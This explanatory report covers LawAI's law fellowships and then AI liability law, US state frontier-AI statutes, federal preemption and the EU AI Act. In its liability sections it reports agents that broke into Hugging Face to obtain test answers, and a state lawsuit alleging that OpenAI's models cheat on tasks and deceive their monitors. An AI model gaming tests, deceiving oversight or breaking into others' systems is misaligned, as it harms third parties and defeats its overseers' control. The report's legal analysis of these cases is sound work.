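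Applications for LawAI's seasonal fellowships then rose from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025, by its own count. Of the 2025 applications, 4,971 were for the summer, and the other 1,118 were presumably for the first winter round, which closed that October. The increase was large, but the figures for 2024 don't quite fit together. LawAI reports that summer applications rose 6.8 times, which implies about 730 in 2024, more than the 638 it gives for all its seasonal fellowships that year.

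LawAI's annual report does not give the number of fellows, so the acceptance rate for 2025 is unknown, but it can't have been high. LawAI spent $5.1 million that year, and 29% of that, about $1.5 million, had to cover fellows' pay, events, offices, contractors and other costs. A fellow who worked the minimum eight weeks at $1,500 a week cost $12,000. The entire $1.5 million would have paid for only about 120 such fellows, or one for every forty summer applications, and the actual number of fellows must have been much lower.

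The 4,971 applications represent a smaller number of serious competitors. Someone who applies for all three tracks sends three applications, and a form that takes only 15 or 20 minutes encourages people to apply even when they have little chance. A strong candidate's chances are probably better than the raw numbers suggest, but nobody outside LawAI can say by how much.

### Who gets in?

The share of applicants from the world's top 20 law schools fell from 63% in 2020 to 24% in 2021, and the share from the top five fell from 39% to 13%. These percentages imply that the number of applicants from top-20 schools also fell, from about 45 to about 36, while the number from everywhere else grew from about 27 to about 112. LPP had started among people at Harvard, and its first call for applications probably spread through their friends and classmates.

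These figures cover only applicants. LPP gave no such breakdown for the people it chose, but it reported that the fifteen fellows of 2021 represented ten countries and four continents.

Two profiles of LawAI fellows give some idea of what a successful application looks like now, though they can't show what is typical. *William Dinneen* describes a Legal Frontiers fellow who had finished one year at Stanford Law School. He had already worked as a research data scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published in leading journals of general science and political science, and co-founded an AI start-up. *Jennifer Lee* describes a Harvard JD student on the US track who had worked at the Department of Commerce and the White House. LawAI accepts law students with no experience of AI, but some of the students it accepts already have substantial careers behind them.

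The formal requirements are much lower. On the US track, LawAI accepts people about to start law school. The EU track is open to exceptional undergraduates in the last year of a law degree, which makes sense in countries where law is a first degree.

Nationality matters less than legal training, and the training requirements have become stricter. In 2025, the US track welcomed people from any country who wanted to apply their skills to American law and policy. Applicants for 2027 need formal study of US law or comparable professional experience. For the winter round of Legal Frontiers, LawAI did not require legal experience and encouraged applications from all jurisdictions. For summer 2027, it expects most successful applicants to have a strong legal background and to know US, EU or UK law well, with rare exceptions. It still accepts outstanding people from fields such as economics and computer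 science if they can explain how their research would help shape law or policy.

The EU track has become easier to enter. Lawyers who have never studied EU law can apply for 2027, which makes it the most accessible of LawAI's tracks for people educated outside the US and Europe. LawAI will also pay the UK visa fee and immigration health surcharge. If the UK refuses the visa, the fellow can work remotely.

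On the US track, LawAI offers help with visas, but applicants who need one can't take part without it. It also considers whether law students can work in person when selecting them, which puts those who can't leave home at a disadvantage. LawAI pays $1,000 to anyone eligible who refers a successful candidate, which gives a smaller advantage to applicants who know people in the field.

### Learning to do the work

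LawAI doesn't publish a syllabus for the fellowship. Fellows learn mainly by doing a project under a mentor, so their projects are the best guide to what they learn.

A legal researcher has to narrow a subject to a question that someone can answer in a summer. LPP's 2023 list of topics included "First Amendment issues related to AI regulation". The First Amendment protects free speech in the United States, and a scholar could spend years on its effect on AI. In its 2024 call, LawAI asked whether some ways of regulating AI would be more likely than others to survive a court challenge, and whether lawmakers could adjust their rules in advance to reduce the risk. A fellow can start on that by choosing two or three proposals and looking for the cases most likely to lead a court to strike them down.

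Published articles can be narrower still. LawAI lists an April 2026 article by Cecil Abungu, a fellow in 2020, on how US negligence law should treat the foreseeability of harms caused by autonomous AI agents. A judge or legislator can use the answer to such a narrow question, though the question can look unambitious.

Fellows also have to learn enough about the technology to avoid proposing rules that can't work. One question in the 2024 call was how a government might require companies to stay able to take down, patch or shut down their models. If a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, other people can keep copies on their own computers that the company can't switch off. A draft rule has to account for those copies to be effective.

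LawAI does not require fellows to have worked on AI before. It offers them question-and-answer sessions with experts and, on the EU track, technical workshops. Legal Frontiers participants who want to do technical research must find a qualified technical supervisor elsewhere. A lawyer can therefore expect to learn enough to ask engineers good questions, but not to be trained in computer science.

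Another skill is admitting what the law doesn't settle. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary on proposals for federal law to displace state AI laws, does this well. It explains that the usual way to interpret an exception for "generally applicable" laws is to look at how courts have read the same phrase in similar settings. LawAI found no cases that clarify the phrase much in this setting, and predicts that different courts will probably reach different conclusions. Someone drafting a bill needs to know that, because if the commentary had presented the most likely reading as settled law, the drafter might have kept a phrase that would take years of lawsuits to clarify.

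Writing for officials takes practice too, because a congressional aide wants to know what the options are and what each would cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) is a primer that gives policymakers a framework for decisions without advocating particular policies. The lead author, Justin Curl, was a JD student at Harvard, and LawAI's editors helped with the text. Nothing in the primer identifies it as a fellowship project, but it shows that a student can lead this kind of work. Curl and Rozenshtein thank twelve people for comments, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Few students could find such a group of readers alone, and access to experienced readers is one of the main things a fellowship can offer.

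Most of the evidence that fellows improve comes from fellows themselves. The EU fellow who credited the legal commentary's review process with better reasoning and writing is one example. Another is Julius Hattingh, a 2025 Legal Frontiers fellow, who told LawAI that the fellowship had changed their idea of what high-impact research means. Stronger evidence comes from LPP's 2022 writing competition, in which Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a 2020 fellow, won first prize. The entries were anonymous and nobody on LPP's staff judged them, but Phillips-Robins may have been an excellent writer before the fellowship.

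### Which parts did fellows value most?

LPP asked the 2021 fellows to rate parts of the programme on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). The highest score, 1.67, was shared by a session on LPP's theory of change (its account of how legal research would lead to a safer world) and talks at what it called the Legal Priorities Lab. Individual calls with LPP's researchers scored 1.63, the closing event 1.60 and individual calls with other fellows 1.55.

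The order means very little, because only 0.12 points separate the top of the list from the bottom and there were only fifteen fellows. Not all of them rated every element. If they gave whole-number scores, an average of 1.63 is possible only with eight answers, and an average of 1.55 only with eleven. One fellow scoring differently could have changed the order. LPP also published only the five elements rated most valuable, so readers can't see which ones fellows found useless.

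The scores suggest that fellows valued contact with other people, since every item on the list is a meeting, a talk or a call. The written comments mostly agree. One fellow wanted more effort to build a community among the fellows, and the shared week in person now partly provides this. Another was grateful for the chance to read calmly without pressure to deliver. LawAI's fellows may have less opportunity for this, because the current programme is closer to live policy debates.

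### From question to publication

Legal scholarship takes a long time to publish. Colin Bradley's two projects from the summer of 2021 appeared in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2022 and the *Stanford Law Review* in 2023. Neither article was about AI, and LPP had decided to concentrate on AI by the time the second came out.

José Villalobos's report on impact litigation, from the same summer, was useful to colleagues at LPP, who built on it in a project on particular litigation strategies against biological risks. In 2022, Laurens Prins of LPP gave a talk on such a strategy at its summer institute.

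Work on AI policy can reach readers much faster. Hattingh was a fellow in the summer of 2025 and by the end of the year had published an article in *Lawfare*, an online magazine on law and national security, about how new AI transparency rules conflict with trade secrets. LawAI lists the article among the Legal Frontiers team's featured publications for 2025. It doesn't say the article was Hattingh's fellowship project, but the timing and the team make that likely. A magazine article can't examine the case law as thoroughly as a law review article, but it can appear while officials are still deciding how to apply the rules.

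The 2025 EU fellows worked on a larger and slower project, a commentary on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The team spent the second half of that year on it, with a dozen outside contributors and its own editors, and announced it in April 2026. A fellow who helped with one chapter would have waited most of a year to see it made public.

Some projects have no obvious publication. LawAI's annual report describes Henry Thompson's economic model of rogue AI agents in some detail but doesn't include it among the featured publications. Thompson may still publish it, since economics journals often take years to publish a paper.

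## What do fellows study in liability law and US regulation?

The Legal Priorities Project gave applicants for its 2023 fellowship nine sample topics, and six of them are still central to LawAI's work on the United States. Three of those six were strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, product liability, and how litigation could reduce the risks of transformative AI. The other three were what authority federal agencies already have, whether the major questions doctrine would stop them from using it, and what the First Amendment allows. The remaining sample topics were a new international organisation, the influence of different jurisdictions on AI development, and a syllabus for a course on law and transformative AI.

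LawAI's *Research* now divides the US team's work into Institutions and Procedures, Law and Compute, and Liability and Insurance Law. Compute and insurance were not on the 2023 list, but LawAI was offering both topics to summer fellows by 2025. International institutions have moved to the Legal Frontiers team, and the syllabus and the comparison of jurisdictions no longer have their own headings. For scholars on the two-year academic fellowship, LawAI's *Law & AI Academic Fellowship* also lists tax and labour law.

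The 2023 list did not mention AI agents. By the autumn of 2026, LawAI was publishing commentaries on rogue agents and AI hackers, largely because of an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were seeking the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had reached five customer datasets. The attack is a good test of the older questions because each branch of liability law handles it differently.

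### Could Hugging Face sue for negligence?

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with carelessness. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached that duty, and so caused damage, meaning a loss of a kind the law compensates.

People generally owe strangers a duty not to injure them or damage their property, but courts are reluctant to extend that duty to purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood, because the businesses had suffered no personal injury or property damage. If Hugging Face lost mainly staff time and customers' trust, it could also struggle to show that it was owed a duty. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes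 that courts extend the duty to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, which would presumably include breaking into someone's computers.

To judge breach, many courts and scholars use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a lab runs a test with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, so the expected harm is $100,000. The lab is negligent if it goes without a more secure test environment that would remove the risk for $50,000, but not if that environment would cost $200,000.

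Real cases seldom come with such numbers, and a victim can't easily find out how a lab trained or monitored its model. Many tort scholars think it will usually be infeasible to prove negligence because AI systems' decisions are so opaque, according to *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in the ALI Adviser, from the American Law Institute, a body that restates US law. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from product law. If a model did something very like a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of negligence. That would help Hugging Face a great deal, but a lab that had been careful might have to persuade a jury of that in every such case.

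Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness and that it was of a foreseeable kind. Whether it was foreseeable often depends on how the court describes it. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would work together to steal test answers from Hugging Face, but anyone could predict that agents set to practise hacking might attack a computer outside the test. Former fellow Cecil Abungu takes up this problem in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, the negligence article on LawAI's site. The strongest objection to a broad description is that nearly every harm becomes foreseeable if a court describes it loosely enough, so foreseeability no longer limits liability. A developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

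California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, objects that such rules assume a single agent with one developer, one deployer and one user. When agents from several companies work together, a victim may not be able to tell which of them caused the harm. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that trace agents' actions before courts have to improvise. It can also be hard to say what counts as one agent, even when every agent belongs to the same company, as in July. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib address this problem in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

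Some scholars think these concerns are overstated. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common assumption that AI is too unusual for existing liability law to handle, and points out that human decisions are imperfect too. The Next Web, reporting on the summer's break-ins, described the law as unsettled, with no rule making the lab that built an agent liable for what it does. Both may be right. Judges have adapted negligence law to railways and cars, but only case by case, and until they do the same for agents, neither victims nor developers can know how the law applies to them.

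### Dynamite, tigers and defective products

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness. If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand, or rubble from a blasting site hits a passer-by, the person responsible pays however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses these examples to explain the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and pose large risks to others even when done carefully. Weil thinks the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

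Strict liability also affects how much risky activity a company does. A lab that runs a thousand dangerous tests, each with reasonable care, is never negligent, but under strict liability it pays for every accident, so it has a reason to run fewer tests.

It is debatable whether frontier AI counts as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that courts have kept small. Training frontier models is uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it, but a defendant would say that it is an ordinary part of life because huge numbers of people use the models.

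Ramakrishnan objects that developers receive only part of the benefit of what they build. Suppose that releasing a model would bring society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would earn $10 million, and cause $20 million in harm. Society would be $80 million better off, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a court could consider the wider benefits and decide that the release was reasonable.

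One possible compromise is to charge the developer for only part of the harm. In this example, the developer would release the model if it had to pay for less than half. Thomas Dorsey, a summer fellow studying for a JD and a doctorate in philosophy, researches partial liability and the incentives of AI firms, according to his LawAI profile. The main difficulty with partial liability is estimating the benefits a company fails to capture, which may be no easier than proving negligence. It would also leave some victims without full compensation.

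As *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, US product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in an individual item, such as a cracked bottle. This rarely fits AI, since every copy of a model is the same. A design defect affects the whole line, and the victim usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. For an agent, a safer design might include more training against breaking into computers, or a requirement to ask a person before using a password it has found. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. This category is little help to a third party like Hugging Face, which never received the product.

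Courts also have to decide whether software is a product. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. Ramakrishnan counts a company's internal use of AI among the gaps in product liability, along with the release of models whose weights anyone can download. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were an example of internal use, since OpenAI hadn't sold them to anyone.

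A court might instead treat an agent like an employee, whose employer pays for wrongs committed on the job. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong. Carelessness is judged against what a reasonable person would have done, and nobody has worked out what a reasonable AI agent would do.

### Weil's charge for disasters

Under all these rules, a company pays only after the harm has happened, and it can't pay more than it has. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this is a serious flaw, because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil did not come through the summer programme, but his paper covers one of LPP's 2023 topics, and he is a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI, according to a Harvard College event notice (2026). The *Oregon Law Review* is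 due to publish the paper under a new title in 2027.

Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident, as before, and also a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the accident is $100,000 and that of the disaster is $1 million. A $500,000 safeguard that removed both risks would be well worth it to society. But if the company ignores the disaster because it could never pay $1 trillion, the safeguard saves the company only $100,000, so the company won't buy it.

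Weil would use punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation, to collect the missing $1 million when the smaller accident happens. Since that accident happens only once in a hundred tests, the court has to charge a hundred times as much:

punitive damages = (chance of disaster × size of disaster) ÷ chance of the accident

= (0.000001 × $1 trillion) ÷ 0.01 = $100 million

The company now expects to pay $1.1 million per test on average, which is the full expected harm, and it buys the safeguard.

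This calculation is the simplest case of Weil's idea, and it works only if preventing the small accident also helps to prevent the large one. A different safeguard might halve the chance of the small accident without making the disaster any less likely. It would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the company $550,000 in expected payments. The company would then have reason to spend half a million dollars on preventing the small accidents that warn of a disaster. Weil acknowledged this danger in a reply to a reader. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large one, and his formula gives this link heavy weight. If the link were only a fifth as strong as in the first example, a simple proportional version of the rule would cut the award from $100 million to $20 million.

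The formula also depends on numbers that nobody knows. The award would be $10 million if a jury thought the chance of disaster was one in ten million, but $1 billion if it thought the chance was one in a hundred thousand. AI experts' estimates of that chance differ by much more than a factor of 100.

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The $100 million award is ten times the compensation, so it might survive. But if the accident had done only $100,000 of damage, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1. The Court also gives the most weight to how blameworthy the defendant was, and Weil wants punitive damages to apply to companies that may not have been malicious or reckless. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not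 punish a defendant for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of a future disaster would be outside it.

The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. But that potential harm was to the same victim. A legislature could authorise Weil's damages by statute, which would give companies fair notice, but due process limits legislatures too. As the law stands, large awards of this kind would probably not survive an appeal.

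Weil also wants companies to carry insurance, with higher requirements for models with more dangerous capabilities. This would help ensure they can pay. But some states, including California and New York, don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule too.

Other scholars accept the aim but doubt that tort law should have such a large role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says that most objections come from people who doubt either the danger of catastrophe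 or the politics of his proposals.

In a later article, Ramakrishnan makes an objection that doesn't depend on either doubt. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for risks or disclose those they find. Under Weil's formula, an internal memo estimating the chance of disaster at one in a million would be a claimant's best evidence, so a sensible company lawyer would advise against writing it. This seems the most serious problem with the proposal, because the public relies on these companies to discover what their models can do. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or neutral experts with legal powers, must check the companies' work in advance.

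### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office relied on two laws that don't require it to show that the state suffered a loss. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe roads.

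The fraud claim has the clearer basis in law. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and says its models cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what it knew, without having to settle how careful a lab should be.

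Nuisance is a riskier claim. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in old houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance too far. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company did not interfere with a right belonging to everyone. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public.

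Foreseeability comes up here too. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security, as reported in Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified. In a negligence case, that reply could hurt OpenAI as well as help it, because a company should expect a danger that its whole industry knows about.

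The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000. It could instead count every misled customer, which would make the total far larger. The state is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the practices and for an order to change them. The order would probably matter most to other labs.

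Florida filed a broader suit over the dangers of ChatGPT in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, nuisance and deceptive practices among the claims, and reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to be held personally liable. Florida's case is therefore more likely to produce a ruling on strict liability for AI, while California's is more likely to produce one on what a lab must do to contain its agents. Either case could settle out of court without a ruling.

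### What the new state laws require

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits as one of the main routes to redress for now, because Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. Some states have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require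 annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. LawAI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?* (2026) explains that a reportable incident must involve death, injury, a catastrophe, or a material increase in the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company that has to report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. These limits help explain why California has gone to court under much older laws.

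SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The law doesn't say what a summary must contain. LawAI wrote an explainer for engineers, an unusual audience for legal writing. It suggests that they press their employers to promise detailed reports in the safety framework, because companies can't depart from a published framework without changing it.

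Matthijs Maas, also a former fellow, had identified internal use as a gap a year before the attack. In *Future Frontiers for Research in Law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) observe that most proposals regulate a model when outsiders first get access to it, although the developer may already have been using it in dangerous ways. The attack supported their point, because it involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. The strongest objection to regulating internal use is that officials would have to see inside the lab, and each additional person with access could leak its secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this objection and ask what limits the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, would put on inspections. They also ask how rules could leave researchers free to find out what a model can do, since a lab barred from running dangerous tests can't learn which abilities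 are dangerous.

### May a state make a company describe its risks?

A law that requires a company to publish something compels it to speak, and the First Amendment protects people and companies from some kinds of compelled speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court held that governments can require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their services, but a requirement to express opinions is much harder to defend.

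Two 2024 decisions show the legal risk to laws like SB 53. A federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and extremism. The same court held that another California law was probably unconstitutional because it made companies assess and report the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. In both cases, the judges thought the state was making companies give opinions on controversial subjects.

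Incident reports look safe by this standard, since a date and a short description are facts. Safety frameworks and risk summaries are more open to challenge, because the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. California can reply that the disclosures concern product safety, not what people may say online, and that SB 53 sets no minimum safety standards and lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. That vagueness makes the reports less useful, but it may help the law survive a challenge. LawAI thinks the state agency receiving the reports could offer companies a template but probably couldn't make them use it.

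Lies have much less protection. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. Bonta's deception claim has a similarly firm legal basis.

Trade secrets, the subject of Julius Hattingh's *Lawfare* article, raise a separate difficulty, since a detailed account of a model's safeguards can also reveal to competitors how the model works. SB 53's confidentiality protections are the best answer, since they let companies tell officials more than they tell the public. But outside researchers, who might notice what officials miss, then see less.

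### Could Congress or the president sweep these laws away?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or a court can find preemption implied when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted, or when Congress meant to regulate the whole subject itself.

All of these require a federal law first. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Legal 500, 2026). In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't cancel a state statute by order, so the task force has to show that a law violates the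 Constitution or conflicts with existing federal rules. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to override state laws in a framework that is also nonbinding.

A common argument against state AI laws is that they burden trade between states, since a lab in Texas can't easily build one model for New York and another for everyone else. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The argument is also weaker against SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 because they mostly require documents, reports and audits, and a company can send different paperwork to different states without changing its model.

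If Congress does act, much will depend on the wording. A law that displaced state rules on AI but spared "generally applicable" laws would probably end all three statutes, because they single out AI developers. Bonta's suit might continue, because negligence, nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law apply to everyone. OpenAI would surely argue that a court order on how it must contain its agents amounts to AI regulation. LawAI predicts that courts would disagree about what "generally applicable" means, and that seems right.

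### What could a federal agency do without a new law?

An agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that wants to decide something of vast economic and political importance must point to clear permission from Congress rather than a vague phrase in an old statute. In 2024, the Court also ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. A month before that decision, LawAI published a post on its *Blog* about what such a ruling could mean for AI.

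If the Commerce Department required a licence to train a frontier model, it might cite the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over industries important to national defence. A court would probably strike the rule down, because Congress has never clearly said that the Act lets the government license software development, and the economic stakes are enormous. In 2023, President Biden used the same Act to impose a more modest requirement, that developers report their largest models and the results of safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before courts had settled whether it was lawful.

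The Federal Trade Commission could bring a case much like Bonta's against a lab that misled people about safety, because Congress has given it power over unfair and deceptive business practices. Such a case is far less likely to count as a major question than a licensing system, since the agency would be applying an old rule to a new kind of company.

The doctrine doesn't affect the states, where elected legislatures rather than agencies passed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A fellow who studies the doctrine is therefore likely to find that a state can do some things today that a federal agency can't, which is one reason preemption matters so much to both sides.

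Legal authority is also of little use to an agency whose staff don't understand the technology. In a February 2026 piece on LawAI's site, Alexandra Jumper, another former fellow, argues that the US Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists, mostly for two-year terms, faces major challenges but can still succeed. Two years may be too short, though, since an engineer who spends the first year learning how an agency works has only one left to help it regulate.

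## What do fellows study in EU law, international law and the design of law-abiding AI?

The European Union regulates the most capable AI models directly, so a fellow on LawAI's EU track starts from a statute rather than from liability cases about wild animals and explosives. Fellows on the Legal Frontiers track often have no statute or cases to start from. They study what countries might agree to do about AI, and whether developers should have to build AI agents that obey the law.

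### Which models does the AI Act cover?

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ calculations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

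Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

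Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model that does. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards:

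6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations

That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations and fall below the threshold, though the Commission could still designate it.

The company can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

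### What does the Code of Practice add?

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security covers those with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept, tests the model against it and reports the results to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

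Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined in July 2025. According to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider of a systemic-risk model that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must satisfy the Commission that it complies in some other way. Signing is attractive because a signatory knows roughly what the regulator expects and doesn't have to work out its own way to show compliance.

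Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, advised the AI Office on the Code's safety chapter. LawAI's EU fellows therefore have a supervisor who saw how the text was developed. LawAI also has an interest in the Code's success, which may influence its researchers' assessments of the Code.

### What can the AI Office enforce now?

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate providers, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It can now also demand access to a model to test it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore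 be fined up to €600 million, far more than under New York's RAISE Act.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days before these powers did. It postponed the separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sells an agent that runs on an OpenAI model, the AI Office supervises both. But if a Dutch start-up builds an agent on the same model, the Dutch authorities normally supervise the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If that agent causes harm, each regulator may think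 the fault lies in the part the other supervises.

The Office may not have enough staff to use its powers. Winter told the European Parliament in July 2025 that Meta had reportedly offered one researcher €190 million, more than the Office's budget. The Office has since gained the support of a 60-member scientific panel and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help it find problems. But the companies it has to examine can still pay far more for the same expertise.

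### Where does the Act allow more than one reading?

The 400-billion-parameter model is almost the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was among the most capable in the world in mid-2024. By late 2026 a model like that is far behind the best. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models, which could mean the most advanced today or the most advanced when Parliament passed the law. A company releasing such a model now would argue that it doesn't match today's most advanced models. The Commission could answer that a model doesn't become harmless because others are more capable. Both readings are reasonable, but the second seems closer to the law's purpose.

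Raising the threshold would avoid some of these disputes. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. A higher threshold would spare companies whose models are now ordinary. However, developers learn to get more out of each calculation, so it would also exempt some models just as capable as those the drafters had in mind.

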